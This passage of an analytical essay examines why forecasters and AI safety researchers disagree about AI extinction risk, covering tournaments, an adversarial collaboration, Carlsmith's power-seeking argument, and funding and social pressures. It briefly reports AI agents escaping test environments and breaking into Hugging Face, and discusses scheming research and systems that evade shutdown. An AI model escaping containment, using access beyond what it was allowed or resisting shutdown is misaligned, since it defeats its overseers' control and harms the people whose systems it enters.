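The reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, are weaker evidence against the high estimates than they first appear. Participants with the best scores were less worried about every risk. Among the top fifth of the AI experts, the median for extinction was 0.24% instead of 3%, but that fifth was five people. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. An expert who put the risk at 20% and made this assumption would miss the superforecasters' median by far more than one who put it at 1%, and so would score worse even if the true risk were 20%. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' better scores came from predicting each other, which may only mean that they know one another.

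Despite this disagreement, both groups would have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and the largest share of 100 extra researchers.

### Eighty hours with the other side

After the tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. The institute therefore ran a second study with fewer people and much closer contact. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their disagreement together and agree on what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the eight-week project, held in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

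The sceptical side consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. All 11 had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned side also had 11 members, who were safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI. The team expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

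The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders. Both sides argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

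During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a world in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population would not count. The concerned group would presumably have given higher figures under a broader definition that counted such a world.

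Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, but little of that movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4. Another lowered theirs after learning more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which is the kind of change the organisers hoped for. One moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

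Ignorance of the arguments can't explain why the sceptics moved so little. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. Both sides agreed, for instance, that the sceptics' case rested on the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real examples. The researchers compared the lists without an independent judge, and some participants still felt misunderstood. But these sceptics knew what instrumental convergence was, and some named it among the best arguments for worry. Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity does not fit these 11 people, though it may hold for many machine learning researchers.

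This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that anyone who studies the case carefully will end up with an estimate near 25%. It is much weaker evidence about how study affects a typical person, because the organisers chose both groups because they disagreed. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament and finished with estimates below 1%. People who found the arguments persuasive in 2022 would not have qualified for the sceptical group in 2023.

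Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Many of those scholars had run experiments together, but the AI participants could not run an experiment on an event in 2100.

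Convergence was also difficult because the two groups started so far apart. To go from 0.1% to 25% by Bayes' rule, a sceptic needs evidence about 330 times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it is not. In the earlier example of an AI model breaking out of its test environment, the evidence was only 1.5 times as likely. It would take more than 14 independent pieces of evidence of that strength to raise the median sceptic's estimate to that of the median concerned participant. A debate can show someone that they have misjudged the evidence, but if both sides start this far apart and judge the evidence in roughly the same way, they will still disagree widely afterwards.

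### Where the two sides part

Much of the project was spent looking for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. The organisers wanted cruxes that would be answered by 2030, so that people could learn something well before 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. But learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7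 points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Someone with a very low estimate has to expect that new evidence will probably change it little. A surprising event could still change it a lot, and the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 were closer to what the sceptics wanted to see than anything available in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would be a cheap and useful study.

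The two sides' longer-term forecasts were surprisingly close. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human performance on over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

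The two groups differed on how soon they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. A sceptic on this question can therefore still expect serious trouble from AI in a few hundred years. Several objected to being called sceptics, and one remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The shorter horizon does not fully explain the disagreement. The groups remained far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with median estimates of 1% and 32%. Their disagreement was therefore about more than whether a few people would survive a catastrophe. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond.

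A separate exercise shows the same split in more detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written a report that breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, had a group of them review the report, and in May 2023 their final medians were as follows:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
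|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do very large damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

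The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps, giving them a combined probability of about 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three steps, they gave 0.5%, compared with his 25%. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from what they thought would happen after people had built powerful systems that are hard to make safe. They expected someone to notice and stop the trouble before it became irreversible.

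Multiplying all six medians gives 5% for Carlsmith and 0.2% for the superforecasters. When the superforecasters gave a single probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, so the way of asking changed their answer by a factor of five. The last step is partly a moral question about whether humans permanently losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. Without that step, the products are 5.4% and 0.5%. The superforecasters also gave a higher estimate for a longer period, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that AI with general human-level abilities arrived by 2070.

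Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' low estimates, because their written arguments had not persuaded him. But he accepted that he had to move somewhat. High estimates from them would have made him more confident in his own, so he could not ignore low ones.

These results help to explain why knowledge of AI narrows the gap so little. Machine learning specialists have an advantage mostly on the early steps, where the two sides roughly agree. The later steps concern governments, companies and wars, and how far to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants started from the many species that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical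 arguments with several steps.

People bring such habits of thought to the field, so the argument filter may select those who readily trust long theoretical arguments, which would produce high estimates. This kind of selection is harder to dismiss as bias than people joining others who share their fears. Trusting long arguments might be a mistake here, or it might be necessary for foreseeing an unprecedented event.

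### Forecasters are selected too

Like the machine learning researchers, the superforecasters may not be neutral. They don't build AI, and their careers don't depend on whether it is dangerous, but selection could still have lowered their estimates. A talented forecaster who concluded in 2018 that AI would probably kill everyone might have quit forecasting elections and oil prices to work on preventing it. The superforecasters who took part in 2022 would then be those who hadn't found the arguments alarming.

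Alarmed superforecasters would probably have to leave in large numbers to lower the group's estimates much. The tournament's AI figures come from 88 superforecasters. If departures had lowered the median from what is now the group's 75th percentile, 44 alarmed people would have to be missing, one for every two who stayed. Superforecasters who join the safety field also don't need to leave the group, since people can forecast alongside another job.

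Some good forecasters do give higher estimates. Several members of the concerned side had strong public records on short-run questions. A reader commenting on the tournament announcement pointed out that some of the most successful entrants in a public forecasting contest, including the group Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that these were a few cases that had happened to attract attention. Some of the higher estimates are also modest. Hadshar reports that Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, about five times the superforecasters' median but below that of the tournament's AI experts.

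The way people become superforecasters is probably a bigger problem than departures. They earned the title on questions that were mostly about politics and economics and had answers within two years. In one large project that compared superforecasters with other people, the average question was open for 214 days. The world usually changes little over such periods, so forecasters who lean towards "nothing much will happen" do well. Such contests therefore select people who expect slow change, which is the assumption that separated the sceptics from the concerned participants. That assumption would mislead them if AI turned out to be an exception, and their results on two-year questions about elections are no evidence of whether it is.

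### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament also asked about the near future, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, but both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

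| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On all four, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results are nowhere near independent, since faster progress in language models would raise every score at once. They are better treated as one surprise, which favours the experts by something like 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent.

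The climate questions had the opposite pattern. The median expert expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them less wrong than superforecasters about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because so many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

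If the superforecasters thought AI progress would be slower than it was, they should now expect powerful AI sooner and raise their estimates of extinction by 2100. Hadshar reports a follow-up question that gives an idea of how much. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' figure was still only a sixth of the experts', and the difference in percentage points had grown. Being wrong about the speed of progress can explain some of the superforecasters' lower estimates, but most of their disagreement with the experts would remain if they corrected that error.

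The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants from either group who were more accurate about 2024 gave different estimates of long-term risks. If they had, outsiders would have some reason to prefer their estimates of AI risk. The institute found correlations close to zero for each long-term risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. But the test used only 38 questions, many of them not about AI, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

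The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

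## Whether funding and community norms raise the estimates

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued with safety researchers for two months, then went back to their own work and friends. Safety researchers stay among colleagues who worry about AI, and many depend on grants from donors who share that worry. This environment could raise their estimates without any new evidence.

There are three ways this could happen. Funders may choose people who already worry. People who depend on the money may shade their answers towards what they think the funder believes. Or colleagues may respect people who give certain numbers and laugh at people who give others. Each would leave different traces:

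| Mechanism | When the estimate changes | Signed and anonymous answers | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders choose the worried | Before the grant | The same | No change |
| Paid people shade their answers | When the funder or its views change | Signed answers lie closer to the funder's view | The person states their private estimate |
| Colleagues reward certain numbers | After joining a group or moving to another | Different, unless the person has come to believe the number | Drifts towards the new group's view |

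No study appears to have tracked safety researchers' risk estimates as they changed funders or moved cities, so the evidence for all three is indirect.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists how much each donor gave to AI safety in 2025 and is expected to give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses.

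| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| All others listed | 32 | 138 |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. The totals count some money twice because Coefficient also gives to other grantmakers on the list. Coefficient's 2026 share would be 62% without the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its safety grants by November.

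The smaller funders are less independent of Moskovitz than they appear in the table. He provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. On the other hand, the table covers only philanthropy, and AI companies pay many safety researchers directly.

Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking has grown very fast. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. In the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff say they expect to make around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money in 2026.

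Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the field's philanthropy is concentrated in the foundation and Good Ventures, and it asks other donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that the real test is whether anyone else could step in if the main funder left, and that for many grantees nobody could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars works largely on global health, so those meetings may not have concerned AI, and he discloses that he runs an advisory business and a fund that stand to gain if donors spread their money.

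There is good evidence that the funders were worried before they gave. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reported that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had long been in the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from recent converts. Some people who now advise donors also hold very high estimates. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, lists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares among its fifteen confirmed evaluators.

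Donors like these will mostly choose applicants who share their concern, with little effort. Coefficient's programme for founding new safety organisations automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, and people who think such risks are negligible would seldom propose work on them. This adds to the selection already described and can explain why funded people give higher estimates than unfunded ones, but it does not change what any of them believes.

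### What critics say the money does

The best-known critique from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021) by Cremer and Kemp, who then worked at Oxford and Cambridge institutes for the study of existential risk. They argue that the field grew up around a "techno-utopian approach", which combines a hope that technology will turn humans into something better, a moral theory that aims to maximise total well-being, and a belief that the far future matters overwhelmingly. They consider this a rare combination of views that happens to appeal to the field's main funders. They report that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for potential risks from AI by December 2021, and that other support had come from the billionaires Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn.

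Their argument is mostly about values and definitions, which can affect a risk estimate without changing anyone's forecast. Under the definition they criticise, a peaceful society that lasts a billion years without much new technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts that definition has more outcomes to include in their estimate. But the definition can't explain much of the gap between the summit's 25% and the machine learning researchers' 5%, because both surveys asked about extinction or disempowerment.

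Events before the paper's publication are more relevant to shading. Cremer reported that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending funders, and had said in private that people who criticised central figures could lose their grants. Others thanked the two authors privately but asked not to be named. Cremer did not know whether the fears were justified, but even mistaken fears could keep people quiet.

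A prominent philosopher in the effective altruism movement responded by offering to fund critical work or help find money for it. Another reader found it inconceivable that Open Philanthropy would cut off an Oxford institute with dozens of researchers over one paper, and thought it likely that at least one of the hundreds of scholars it had funded had contradicted it. Later critics answered that a lack of examples proves little, because people who are too afraid to publish produce no examples. That is true, but it also makes the claim very hard to test. The episode concerned criticism of the field's moral outlook and leading figures, and it doesn't show that anyone raised a risk estimate to please a donor.

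Critics have also objected to the funding of AI Impacts, whose backers include Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt said in Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether effective altruists should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced how the survey asked about extinction. Katja Grace replied that she could hardly stop people from calling her team effective altruists, but that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. She also said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

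The results are a better defence against the charge of funding bias than Grace's own record. If worried donors were paying for alarming numbers, they didn't get them from AI Impacts, whose 5% median makes safety researchers look extreme. Open Philanthropy, which considers the risk high, also paid for the adversarial collaboration that published some of the lowest estimates in this dispute, with the sceptics' median barely moving from 0.1%.

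The same funders now also pay for some of the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a safety group with a Coefficient grant of about $36 million, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two researchers from METR. The break-in itself is not in dispute, and OpenAI, which invited the investigators, had no interest in making its own agents look worse. Both facts weaken any suspicion that a group like Redwood read too much into what it found.

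### Whether alarm pays

Defenders of the field often say that nobody would choose AI safety for the money. In a debate about why safety researchers gave higher estimates than forecasters, one person joked that the job was not among the top thousand ways to become rich and famous. Another replied that these researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. A third pointed out that the same reasoning applies equally well to AI developers, who benefit from playing the risk down, and to people who study nuclear war or climate change.

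The first of these arguments suggests that early entrants were sincere when they joined, but someone who took a pay cut at 25 may still find at 35 that their income, friends and reputation all depend on one belief. The financial sacrifice has also become smaller. Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries so that they can compete for talent, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to safety or biosecurity work. If only the most convinced people joined when the field had little money, recent entrants should on average be less worried than earlier entrants were when they joined. A survey that recorded when people joined and their risk estimate at the time could check this.

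The scarcity of workers should weaken the incentive further. Attendees widely agreed in memos for the 2026 summit that the field was short of talent rather than money. A skilled engineer who decided that the risk was small could probably find another well-paid job within weeks, though leaving friends and a sense of purpose would be harder.

Safety researchers also do not need a high estimate to justify their jobs. A 1% chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, which would justify large budgets by most standards. Even the superforecasters in the tournament, whose estimates were very low, gave AI the largest share of extra money. A safety researcher therefore has a clear financial reason not to say one in a million, but much less reason to say 25% instead of 5%. The gap between the medians lies almost entirely above 5%, so the need to justify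 a salary does not explain it well.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff give some of the field's highest risk estimates, lost the support of two of the richest donors it could have had. The member of its communications staff who disputed the Samotsvety forecaster's selection argument said that MIRI's first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, backed it because he thought its people were techno-optimists and stopped within a few years when he found them too gloomy. The same person doubted that MIRI had more money than it would have had as an optimistic organisation. MIRI's staff are not neutral on this question, and nobody can observe what an optimistic MIRI would have raised. Good Ventures, the field's largest source of money, also stopped funding MIRI at one point, along with other groups from the rationality community (a loose network of people interested in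 better reasoning, many of whom worry about AI), though the reason may have had nothing to do with risk estimates.

A more general check is whether estimates rose with funding. Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, about five times the total Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk up to December 2021. The median estimates were 20% and 30% on the two questions in the 2021 survey of safety researchers, and 25% at the 2026 summit. The questions and respondents differed, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate rise. AI also improved enormously in those years, which would make the direction of any influence unclear. But high estimates were already common when the field had much less funding.

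### Prizes for changing the funders' minds

Large funders have twice offered to pay people who could show that the funders' estimates were wrong. In September 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own probabilities, including a 15% chance that humanity would lose its future through loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that someone built AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an argument that moved this estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%.

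Entrants who wanted the prize money had a better chance of reaching these thresholds by arguing for lower risk than for higher risk. By Bayes' rule, lowering the estimate from 15% to 7% takes evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the danger is not real as if it is, while raising it to 35% takes evidence about 3.1 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. For the larger prize, the factors are 5.7 for lowering the estimate and 17 for raising it. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest closed, so nobody learned whether the Future Fund would have changed its estimate.

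Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023 and divided $225,000 among six essays. Most of the winners argued that AI was less dangerous or further away than many in the field believed. One used interest rates to argue that financial markets did not expect AI to transform the world within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly become capable and uncontrollable. Another winner estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their trainers.

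The judges made clear that they did not agree with everything in the winning essays, and the announcement reported no change in anyone's probabilities. The funder, Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have become much less worried afterwards. In 2025, it wrote that it had long found the theoretical case for catastrophic risk convincing and was seeing more and more evidence for it. An unmoved judge might be stubborn, or might have heard these arguments before and already allowed for them. We can't tell which from the contest, because the judges did not publish their estimates from before and after they read each essay.

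The prizes count against the simplest form of the funding argument, in which funders pay only people who say the risk is high. But the 2023 prize money was about 1/750 of what the foundation committed to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding the following year. That larger sum could support careers for people who think the risk is high, while a critic could win $50,000 for an essay.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, see prize competitions differently. They describe a community with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, sustained by four activities that strengthen each other: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prizes. They give the example of a student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, uses them to choose a career, and goes on to read research that the community's members have posted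 there. On this view, even a contest for critics keeps the discussion among people who accept the community's questions and want its approval.

This account of how an outlook spreads is plausible, but it also fits many other fields. Medical students read assigned books, get career advice from doctors and compete for prizes that doctors judge. To show that the culture raises risk estimates, researchers would have to measure the student's estimate at each stage and compare it with the estimate of a similar student who read the same arguments alone.

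### Pressure towards high numbers

The Samotsvety forecaster who put the risk at about 10% also described feeling this pressure. People in the forecaster's circle were expected to accept Nate Soares' objection that Joe Carlsmith's method, which splits the case for catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities, gives answers that are too low. The forecaster wanted to give that objection some weight without treating it as settled, and felt that this was not welcome.

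The forecaster had also noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area. This looked like social pressure, since leaders there seemed to treat short timelines and high risk as the rational views to hold. Taking people out of their usual surroundings makes them more receptive to both true and false ideas. The forecaster had taken part in a rationality camp for teenagers that worked somewhat like this. The Center for Applied Rationality originally ran the camp, and the forecaster quoted one of the center's co-founders, who had since left, as saying that the center's workshops had a mostly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI in a particular way and perhaps recruiting them.

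These are serious complaints from people who were there, but they concern one cluster of organisations, mainly between 2016 and 2019. The camp later separated from the centre and, according to one of its instructors, tried to reduce these problems. The forecaster acknowledged that perhaps nobody still held the worldview being criticised.

The Bay Area pattern has other explanations too. People who have become more worried are more likely to move there, and once there, they meet employees of the leading AI companies who know things that outsiders don't. A good test would compare people who moved with people who had accepted a job there but could not get a visa. If both groups became more worried over the next year, the move would not be the cause. If only the movers did, the cause could be social pressure or better information, and asking them what they had learned could help distinguish the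 two.

Social pressure could easily arise in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders work in the same few buildings, and researchers often live with and date one another. It warns that people in this bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. It also cites scientists who fear that research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own goals, is repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They think that researchers worried about AI may be too quick to see rogue behaviour in ambiguous results, and that a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, so at least some criticism of the field's insularity comes from inside the same network.

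In the dispute over the 2026 summit, one commenter complained that the guests were like-minded. Another then named five groups that care about existential risk but fall outside the effective altruist cluster: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter who had listed the groups cared more about whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each one, and guessed that the summit would score in the middle on that measure.

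A narrow guest list would have biased the summit's 25% median, but the direction is unclear. Inviting more academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered it, while inviting more people from MIRI and the pause campaign would almost certainly have raised it. In the 2021 survey, MIRI's handful of respondents gave a median of 70% on the question about AI systems not doing what people intended. The organisers seem to have drawn mainly on the middle of the field's range, which would affect the spread of the answers more than their level.

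The complaint about memos is stronger for the questions on priorities. Several widely read memos called for more work on the danger of a small group using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then said this deserved more resources. The person who replied said that the organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and that memos on risks from AI under human control were popular. Popular memos could reflect attendees' existing opinions as well as shape them.

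The same answers seem inconsistent with a community that rewards fear of rogue AI above everything else. The average answer on resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research as one of the three areas that most needed significantly more money. People who felt pressure to exaggerate the danger of AI takeover would probably not have favored slightly fewer resources for preventing it.

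### Pressure to sound moderate

Social pressure can also push estimates down. One researcher who answered the 2020 survey felt uneasy about answering 65% to questions where reputable effective altruists would probably say 10%, and worried about making the community look strange. The researcher gave the honest figure anyway, believing the survey was anonymous. But the same researcher had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities when talking to two people who seemed likely to be put off by predictions of early AI, and noticed this afterwards.

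The organiser of the 2021 survey, who also defended MIRI in the selection debate, gave several reasons why public estimates might generally be too low. Scientists sound sober when they call a risk unlikely but worth attention, and like cranks when they call it likely. The organiser thought this had led experts to understate the danger of COVID-19 in early 2020. People with high estimates may also keep quiet for fear of causing a panic, which could speed up the race to build AI or produce bad laws. They also have more to explain, since most listeners assume that the world will go on much as before. And because few people publish estimates, a few early optimists could influence the estimates that follow.

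Social pressure can push estimates up or down, depending on the audience. The organiser thought the safest position among effective altruists in 2023 was a medium probability, high enough to take AI seriously but lower than MIRI's. Among machine learning researchers, 10% could already sound crazy, while some groups of friends would look down on anyone below 90%. The summit's results partly fit this account. Answers from 20% to 29% were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more. Strong social penalties for extreme answers would have reduced that number, at least if respondents expected others to see their answers.

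Funders can add to the pressure for moderation. According to Manifund, the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. Its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, favours off-switches and speed limits for AI and has given a high risk estimate, so this rule is about tone. But an applicant who isn't sure what the rule covers may choose to sound calmer than they feel.

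Comparing anonymous answers with signed ones should show whether researchers overstate or understate their estimates in public. When the anonymised 2021 results came out, a reader compared them with about 15 earlier estimates, many of them given publicly by people at the same organisations. The new results were roughly the fourth highest. If researchers exaggerated in public to please funders, the anonymous results should have ranked low, so the high ranking better fits the idea that they hold back in public.

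The same reader pointed out that three earlier anonymised surveys had all given lower results than the 2021 one, so anonymity alone can't have produced the high figures. The 2020 survey, the closest comparison, had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, against 30% and 40% on the broader 2021 question.

Some of that difference comes from who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in 2021, but only 1 of 43 in 2020. Excluding MIRI staff and everyone who named no employer lowers the 2021 mean to 28%, much closer to 23%, although the median falls only to 26%. Respondents in 2020 also had to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The 2021 organiser worked at MIRI, was known to hold a high estimate, and acknowledged that this might have influenced respondents, who knew who was running the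 survey even if they answered anonymously.

The comparison shows no sign that safety researchers inflate the estimates they sign, and it is too confounded to show how much they deflate them. It also can't detect social influence on what people sincerely believe. Someone who has heard colleagues say 25% for years may come to believe it, and will then give that figure whether or not they have to sign it.

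### Equity and status at the AI companies

Staff at AI companies have the opposite financial interest. Many own shares whose value depends on the technology selling well and on governments not restricting it too much. One employee's risk estimate will rarely move the share price, so employees have little to gain from lying about it. Motivated reasoning seems a more likely problem, because it is unpleasant for people to believe that the work making them rich may also kill everyone.

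The companies also control what their employees publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and people began to avoid projects they did not expect to pass the review. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that claims about how good AI will be face a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This control affects both the evidence and the opinions that reach outsiders.

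Company leaders have more complicated incentives. They sometimes warn of catastrophe and then present their own firm as the responsible one that has to build the technology first, which Transformer calls safety-washing. A founder can profit when customers and regulators believe that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous but that the company can handle it. An estimate of 10% or 20% fits that message better than 0.1% or 90% would. Leaders who give such estimates may be sincere, but their numbers should not be treated as statements against their own interest.

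The 2021 safety survey, like the equal medians of industry and academic researchers in 2023, shows little sign that company money lowers estimates. On its broader question, OpenAI respondents gave a median of 26%, the same as the median for everyone who named an employer other than MIRI. But the sample included only a few OpenAI employees, and their shares were worth far less than they would be by 2026.

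Wealth from AI companies is about to matter more in the safety field. TNW reports one estimate that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $37 billion for all causes. Even a small part would exceed everything donors now spend on AI safety, and the money would shrink if AI companies lost value.

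These donors made their fortunes by building AI or backing it. They may prefer grantees who think that the danger is real and that careful companies can manage it, which would favour moderate estimates over very low or very high ones. Some funders are trying to limit the influence of such money. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient and Good Ventures by default donate the shares they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their policy work doesn't depend on those companies' success. If pay does influence estimates, then as the sources of funding change, newly funded groups should eventually give more moderate estimates in surveys than the groups that relied on Moskovitz's or Tallinn's money.

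### What a resignation can show

The researchers who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and spoke publicly about the danger acted against the incentives their employers gave them. Jacob Coxon gave up his equity, which is evidence against the idea that alarmed insiders are merely advertising their employer's product.

However, leaving an AI company now requires less sacrifice than it used to. Coefficient Giving says that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and its programme for founders offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A well-known former employee may also gain readers, invitations and the respect of other people worried about AI. These rewards need not have motivated any particular person, and a grant for a new organisation does not replace lost shares. But a resignation in 2026 is weaker evidence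 of conviction than it would have been before such funding was available.

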